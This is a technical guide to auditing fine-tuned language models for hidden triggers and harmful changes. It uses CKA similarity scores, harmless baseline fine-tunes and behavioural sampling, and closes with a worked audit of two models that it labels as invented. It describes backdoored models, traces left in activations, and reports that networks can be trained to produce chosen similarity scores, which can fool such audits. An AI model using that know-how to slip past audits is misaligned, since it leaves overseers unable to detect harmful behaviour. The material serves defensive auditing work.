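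The distance between independently trained models is too lenient a threshold for a fine-tuning audit, because fine-tuning could destroy most of a layer's structure without exceeding it. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the original. The CKA distance exceeded that between two networks trained from different random seeds only after almost all the components were deleted.

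A harmless fine-tune is a much closer comparison. All fine-tuning changes a model, so *SilentCall* (2026) compared each model that had a hidden trigger for unwanted actions with a benign model trained by the same recipe on the same data without the poisoned half. Activations on 500 ordinary prompts separated the poisoned model from the benign one clearly at 8 billion parameters but only barely at 4 billion.

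*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used an even stricter control, which replaced compliance with refusals in the answers to harmful prompts and changed nothing else. A general weight-inspection method distinguished the harmful models from the controls with an AUROC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's own method, which compares weight changes with banks of known harmful and benign models, reached 0.998 when 5 per cent of the training objective was harmful. Nobody seems to have run the same test with CKA.

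The harmless runs should resemble the suspect run in training data as well as settings. In *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), final-layer CKA with the original Llama-3-8B depended on the text used for further training, and scientific papers caused the largest average change. Auditors should also compare runs layer by layer, because *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning changes the later layers most. An auditor who reports only the most changed layer should compare it with the most changed layer of each harmless run.

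One harmless run is not enough, because runs also differ from one another. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a CKA-based distance between fine-tuned copies of BERT tracked real functional differences between them. If $b$ of $m$ harmless runs changed at least as much as the suspect model, the p-value is

$$\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

With five harmless runs, the p-value can't go below 1/6, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs. Auditors with fewer runs can follow *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026), which divides each behavioural change by its standard deviation across random seeds, though a standard deviation from five runs is imprecise. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) resamples both the stimuli and the people in brain studies. An auditor could likewise resample the prompts and the harmless runs, so that the confidence interval accounts for variation in both.

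A small or noisy audit will rarely reject the harmless null, so failing to reject it does not show that a model is unchanged. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) counts a change as small only if the whole 90 per cent interval lies within 5 percentage points of zero, and otherwise reports only that it detected no change. A similarity audit can do the same by stating in advance how far a score may fall below those of the harmless runs, then checking that the whole interval for the difference stays within that margin.

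## Deciding what the extreme points mean, with a worked audit

Harmless fine-tunes show how much change to expect in the bulk of the rows, but the auditor still has to explain the extreme ones. An extreme row can come from a recording or pooling mistake, a feature the model learned in pretraining, or the change the audit is meant to detect. The auditor can rarely tell which from the activation matrix alone.

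### Artefact, inherited feature or real change

The easiest check is to rerun the flagged prompt. The auditor loads both models at the same numerical precision, gives each one the prompt by itself, and confirms that both received the same tokens.

Running the prompt on its own matters because software pads the shorter prompts in a batch with filler tokens. Code that reads the last position of every prompt would then record a filler token's activations for some of them. Hossain and colleagues avoided this in their guard-model audit by taking the last token that was not padding. Numerical precision also matters because developers often fine-tune models in compressed form, as Hossain and colleagues did by storing the weights in 4 bits. An auditor who compared such a model with a 16-bit copy of the original would measure the effects of both compression and fine-tuning.

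An extreme value that disappears in the rerun was an artefact. The auditor should then fix the cause and record all the prompts again, because the same fault may have changed other rows less visibly.

If the extreme value remains, the next step is to look for it in the reference model and the harmless fine-tunes. A row that is extreme in all of them and in the suspect model is probably a feature inherited from pretraining. A row that is extreme only in the suspect model, or in every model except the suspect one, points to an unusual effect of the suspect fine-tune.

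Inherited features can have ordinary causes. Macocco and colleagues linked last-layer outlier dimensions to common words. These dimensions are a useful shortcut, since "the" and "a" alone made up 7.5 per cent of the correct next tokens in the study's data. A prompt may therefore have a long last-layer row because the model predicts a common word next. The auditor can check this by looking at the model's prediction.

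Paraphrases help to find the part of the prompt that produces the extreme value. The auditor needs some that keep the suspicious word or format and change everything else, and others that keep the meaning but remove that word or format. Ordinary paraphrases can mislead because an extreme value that vanishes with new wording looks like an accident, even though a model with a hidden trigger may also respond only to the exact wording.

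Finally, the auditor samples many responses to the flagged prompt and its variants from both models. Flagged inputs are a good place to look for differences in behaviour. The image networks that Kolling and colleagues compared disagreed on the images with low pointwise similarity and misclassified most of them. Even if both models respond alike to a flagged prompt, the internal change may still matter in a longer conversation or a different task.

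| Check | Artefact | Inherited feature | Change made by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun alone, with the same tokens and precision | extreme value usually disappears | remains | remains |
| Variants of the prompt | depends on length, padding or software settings | often follows a token or format | follows whatever fine-tuning affected |
| Harmless fine-tunes | differs between recording set-ups | same as in the reference and the suspect model | differs from the suspect model |
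| Responses of both models | no difference once the inputs match | usually alike | may differ, perhaps only on rare inputs |

The categories can overlap. If fine-tuning removes a feature that the reference model learned in pretraining, the extreme value is inherited but its loss is a real change. The auditor should write down in advance what each outcome will mean. If the plan doesn't cover a case, the row can be classified by a colleague who hasn't seen the scores and so doesn't know which answer would help the model pass.

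### Findings in the rows that audits discard

Excluding start tokens protects CKA, but it can also remove evidence of what a fine-tune did. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. The models had learned things such as false facts, bad advice or a secret word. For each pair, the researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning through both models and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions.

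These average differences contained information about the fine-tuning data. When the researchers translated them into the words the model associates with them, between 20 and 80 per cent of the words were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the models. Adding an average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote produced text resembling its training data. An AI agent that had these clues and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that had 50 questions but no clues.

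A similarity audit could easily miss such a trace. Later token positions generally carried less information, so an audit that drops the first token or keeps only the last token loses some of the best evidence. Centring also removes any shift that is the same for every prompt. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the average difference between the two models at each early position, before centring, alongside the same figure for the harmless fine-tunes.

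Finding no trace is weak evidence that nothing happened. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed most of the trace. In one Llama model, adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

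### Why an audit needs two results

A robust score can miss an important change if that change is rare. If a score barely moves when 5 per cent of the rows have arbitrary values, it will also barely move when fine-tuning alters the model's response to only 1 per cent of the prompts, because that changes only 1 per cent of the rows. For example, the triplet index described in the opening section would hardly move if four rows out of 400 changed, even if those were the four prompts on which the model became dangerous. Linear CKA can move a lot when the same four rows change, but it would move just as much if they contained a padding mistake.

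The auditor needs information from outside the activation matrices to resolve this conflict, which the reruns, variants and behavioural tests provide. A similarity score depends only on the two matrices, and a software fault could in principle produce the same matrices as a hidden behaviour, in which case even a better formula would give both the same score. Changing the tolerance doesn't help either, because a score that ignores only 0.5 per cent of the rows reacts to a change in 1 per cent of them whether it is real or an artefact.

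In simulations by Leyder and colleagues, ordinary distance correlation detected relations among extreme values better than the robust biloop version, but it was the worst of the versions tested when more of the relation lay in the centre of the data. Neither version is the right choice for an auditor who doesn't know where the change will be.

An audit should report the similarity of the bulk of the rows. Separately, it should list each extreme row or group with its length in both models, the likely explanation and the checks that support that explanation. It can also give the cosine between the two models' activation vectors for the same input.

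A rule fixed in advance prevents the auditor from choosing the more convenient of the two results. For example, the rule could be that a model passes only if its bulk score is acceptable and every extreme row has a harmless explanation. Four rows are too few to support any conclusion on their own, but once the auditor knows what they have in common, 50 new prompts of the same kind make a proper test.

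A team that monitors hundreds of training checkpoints wants one number per checkpoint and doesn't have time to investigate every odd row. It could track the robust score and the number of rows whose relative length has at least doubled or halved, and investigate only when either changes more than it does in harmless runs.

### Behaviour too rare for the probe set

A separate account of the extremes covers only inputs in the probe set. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 400 has a 67 per cent chance of containing no such prompt, and then neither a raw nor a robust score can reflect it.

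Behavioural tests have the same limit. If 400 prompts with one response each produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 7,500 per million requests.

Sampling each prompt many times extracts more information from a small set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each prompt the probability $p$ that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then forecast the highest probability that a much larger number of prompts would contain. The method converts each probability into

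$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and uses the ten highest values. Plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, these values tend to lie on a straight line, which one can extend to rarer prompts. Suppose the worst of 400 prompts has a probability of 1 per cent, the tenth worst has 0.1 per cent, and the values between them lie on the line. The forecast for the worst of 40,000 prompts is then about 13 per cent.

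Estimating such small probabilities by sampling would take thousands of responses per prompt. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one specific harmful output, or of a key word in it, from the model's token probabilities. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests, the method underestimated the highest risk about a third of the time. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains, which is a large assumption for a model with a hidden trigger.

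Another method exaggerates what fine-tuning changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses the scores, called logits, that a model gives to every possible next token. At each step, it replaces the fine-tuned model's logits with

$$\text{logits}_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}}-\text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

where "before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning and $\alpha$ is a positive number. In one experiment, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. On an unrelated prompt about a marriage, about one response in 10,000 was harmful. With $\alpha=0.3$, it was one in 30. An auditor who samples 400 ordinary responses at the lower rate has only a 4 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one, while about 90 amplified responses give a 95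 per cent chance.

Amplification helps the auditor find a behaviour that can then be measured in the ordinary model. As the Goodfire researchers point out, the amplified rate does not estimate how often users will see that behaviour. It would be sensible to amplify the harmless fine-tunes too, in case exaggerating any difference produces odd answers. The method also raised the rate of a backdoored model's hidden behaviour without the trigger from one response in 5,000 to one in 50. But that model already showed the behaviour occasionally without the trigger. A better-hidden backdoor might not, and the method would then have little to amplify.

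All these tests require someone to recognize the unwanted behaviour when it appears. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks: people write them, so they cover only risks that somebody has already thought of. An unexplained group of extreme rows is useful partly because it can direct the auditor to inputs that no benchmark covers.

### Models from untrusted sources

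Davari and colleagues and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) report training networks, including language models, to produce chosen CKA patterns with little loss of accuracy.

A good score therefore means less when the auditor does not know how a model was trained. Davari and colleagues urge particular caution in such cases, for example with downloaded pretrained models. The same caution applies to robust scores. For a model from an untrusted source, an auditor can treat a surprising score as a reason to investigate, but should not clear the model because of a reassuring one. Clearing it requires behavioural tests on prompts the developer has not seen and, where one exists, a verifiable record of the training.

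### A worked audit

This audit is invented, but its CKA scores follow from the closed formula for extreme rows. A developer fine-tuned the same reference model twice to produce models A and B. The claim is that fine-tuning left each model's internal response to safety prompts essentially unchanged.

The probe set has 400 different prompts, 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. Each prompt supplies one row, taken from its last token at a layer chosen in advance. The plan is to trim the longest 2 per cent of rows, check the result by scaling rows to unit length, and compare both models with 19 harmless fine-tunes. A model passes if the whole interval for its bulk score stays within 0.05 of the harmless average and every extreme row has a harmless explanation.

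Across all 400 prompts, linear CKA with the reference is 0.23 for A and 0.96 for B. An auditor who used only these scores would reject A and pass B.

Screening shows why that would be premature. In the reference model, four prompts have rows 10 times the typical length, while the next longest is about 1.5 times. Removing these four raises the participation ratio from 3.8 to 16, while removing four random prompts leaves it near 3.8. The extreme-point weight is already 4, even though the first principal component holds only about half of the variance. The same four rows are just as long in B as in the reference, but in A they lie close to the bulk's mean, so they are one-sided extremes in the comparison with A.

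The auditor next removes the four prompts, first one at a time and then together.

| Extreme prompts removed | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Two | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Three | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| All four | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Removing any one of the four prompts changes little because the others mask its effect. Removing three makes the two models look about equally similar to the reference, and removing all four reverses their order.

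The robust scores agree with the last row. Trimming 2 per cent removes these four prompts and the four next longest, and gives about 0.95 for A and 0.40 for B. Scaling every row to unit length keeps all 400 prompts and gives about 0.94 and 0.40.

Shuffling the 396 remaining prompts gives a chance level of about 0.04, so both models are still clearly related to the reference. Suppose the 19 harmless fine-tunes score between 0.93 and 0.98 on these prompts, with an average of 0.96. A scores 0.01 below that average. If the 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.01, A meets the condition for the bulk. B scores lower than all 19, which gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05.

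The four extreme prompts still need an explanation. They are harmful requests written as entries in a form, and all end in the same closing bracket. A recording artefact is unlikely because both models received identical tokens and running the prompts one at a time gives the same row lengths. If software had removed the bracket before A received the prompts, fixing that might have raised A's raw score to 0.997 and explained the extreme rows.

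The auditor varies the prompts to find what produces the long rows. When the auditor replaces the bracket with a full stop, the reference model's row shrinks to an ordinary length. A harmless request in the original format still produces a row about 10 times the typical length, so the large activation comes from the format, not the harmful content. All 19 harmless fine-tunes also have this activation, so it is an inherited feature that A has lost.

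The p-value for this loss is again 0.05. Since the audit tests two things for each model, a cautious auditor would want each p-value to be at most 0.025, which requires 39 harmless runs. Nineteen runs are enough to justify a closer look, but the conclusion then has to depend more on the behavioural test.

For that test, the auditor writes 50 new harmful requests in the form format and samples 20 responses to each prompt from every model.

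| Test | Reference | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 196 ordinary harmful prompts | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmful answers, 50 new form-style prompts | 2% | 31% | 3% |
| Refusals, 200 harmless prompts | 4% | 4% | 5% |

A behaves like the reference on ordinary prompts but answers nearly a third of the harmful requests in the form format. A would have passed on the robust score alone. The raw score of 0.23 flagged it, but a harmless software fault could have produced the same value. B has changed internally on most prompts, but the tests show no clear loss of safety.

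The auditor could write this verdict on A:

Model A does not pass. On 396 of 400 prompts, its activations are about as similar to the reference model's as those of harmless fine-tunes (linear CKA 0.95, harmless range 0.93 to 0.98). The other four prompts are harmful requests laid out as forms. They produce very large activations in the reference model and in all 19 harmless fine-tunes, but not in A. A gives harmful answers to 31 per cent of new requests in this format, compared with 2 per cent for the reference. We do not know whether the missing activations cause these answers, or whether other formats have the same effect.

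And this one on B:

> Model B's activations differ from the reference model's across most prompts, so the claim that B is essentially unchanged is false. Without four extreme prompts, linear CKA is 0.40, well below the harmless range of 0.93 to 0.98. The score of 0.96 on all prompts comes from four large activations that B shares with the reference. We found no clear increase in harmful answers or in refusals of harmless requests. We do not know what the internal change does, and our tests could have missed behaviour that appears on fewer than about one prompt in 100.

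The one-in-100 limit in the verdict on B is a rough figure for prompts like those in the probe set. If a type makes up 1 per cent of such prompts, a set of 400 has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one example of it.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the traces in their fine-tuned models mattered by replacing that part of the activations with the original model's. The fine-tuned models then predicted their own training data less well, so the traces had been helping them. The auditor could run a similar test on the open question about A by copying the reference model's activation at the closing bracket into A and sampling again. If refusals return, the lost activation is probably part of the cause. If they don't, A's behaviour depends at least partly on something else.

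### What the audit report must state

Small omissions can make an audit hard to judge or repeat. Hossain and colleagues call their Granite Guardian model 3.0-2B in one place and 3B in another. They recorded WildGuard's activations at four layers, but their main table covers only the last one.

An audit report should include the following:

- **Claim:** what the audit tested, which result would have contradicted it, and any departure from the original plan.
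- **Models:** exact versions, numerical precision, and whether the software added a BOS marker or padding.
- **Prompts:** how many different prompts there were, what they covered, and which ones repeated or shared a template. The content matters because, as *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B produced similar activations on web text but differed in their later layers on instructions.
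- **Activations:** the layers, token positions and pooling method, with results for every layer recorded.
- **Score:** the full definition, including centring, debiasing, the distance or kernel and its bandwidth.
- **Raw result:** the score on all rows, the longest rows in each model relative to the median, and the participation ratio with and without them.
- **Robust result:** the score, its settings, the cross-check, and a list of the rows or columns that it removed or reduced.
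- **Extreme rows:** whether each group was shared or one-sided, the likely explanation, and the outcome of the rerun, the variants and the comparison with harmless fine-tunes.
- **Excluded positions:** the average activation difference between the models at the start token and any other position left out.
- **Baseline:** the chance level, the number of harmless runs, their range of scores, and an interval for the difference from them.
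- **Behaviour:** the number of prompts, the number of responses to each, the rate of unwanted answers, and the rate of refusals on harmless requests.
- **Unknowns:** which explanations remain open, and how rare a behaviour could be before the tests would probably miss it.
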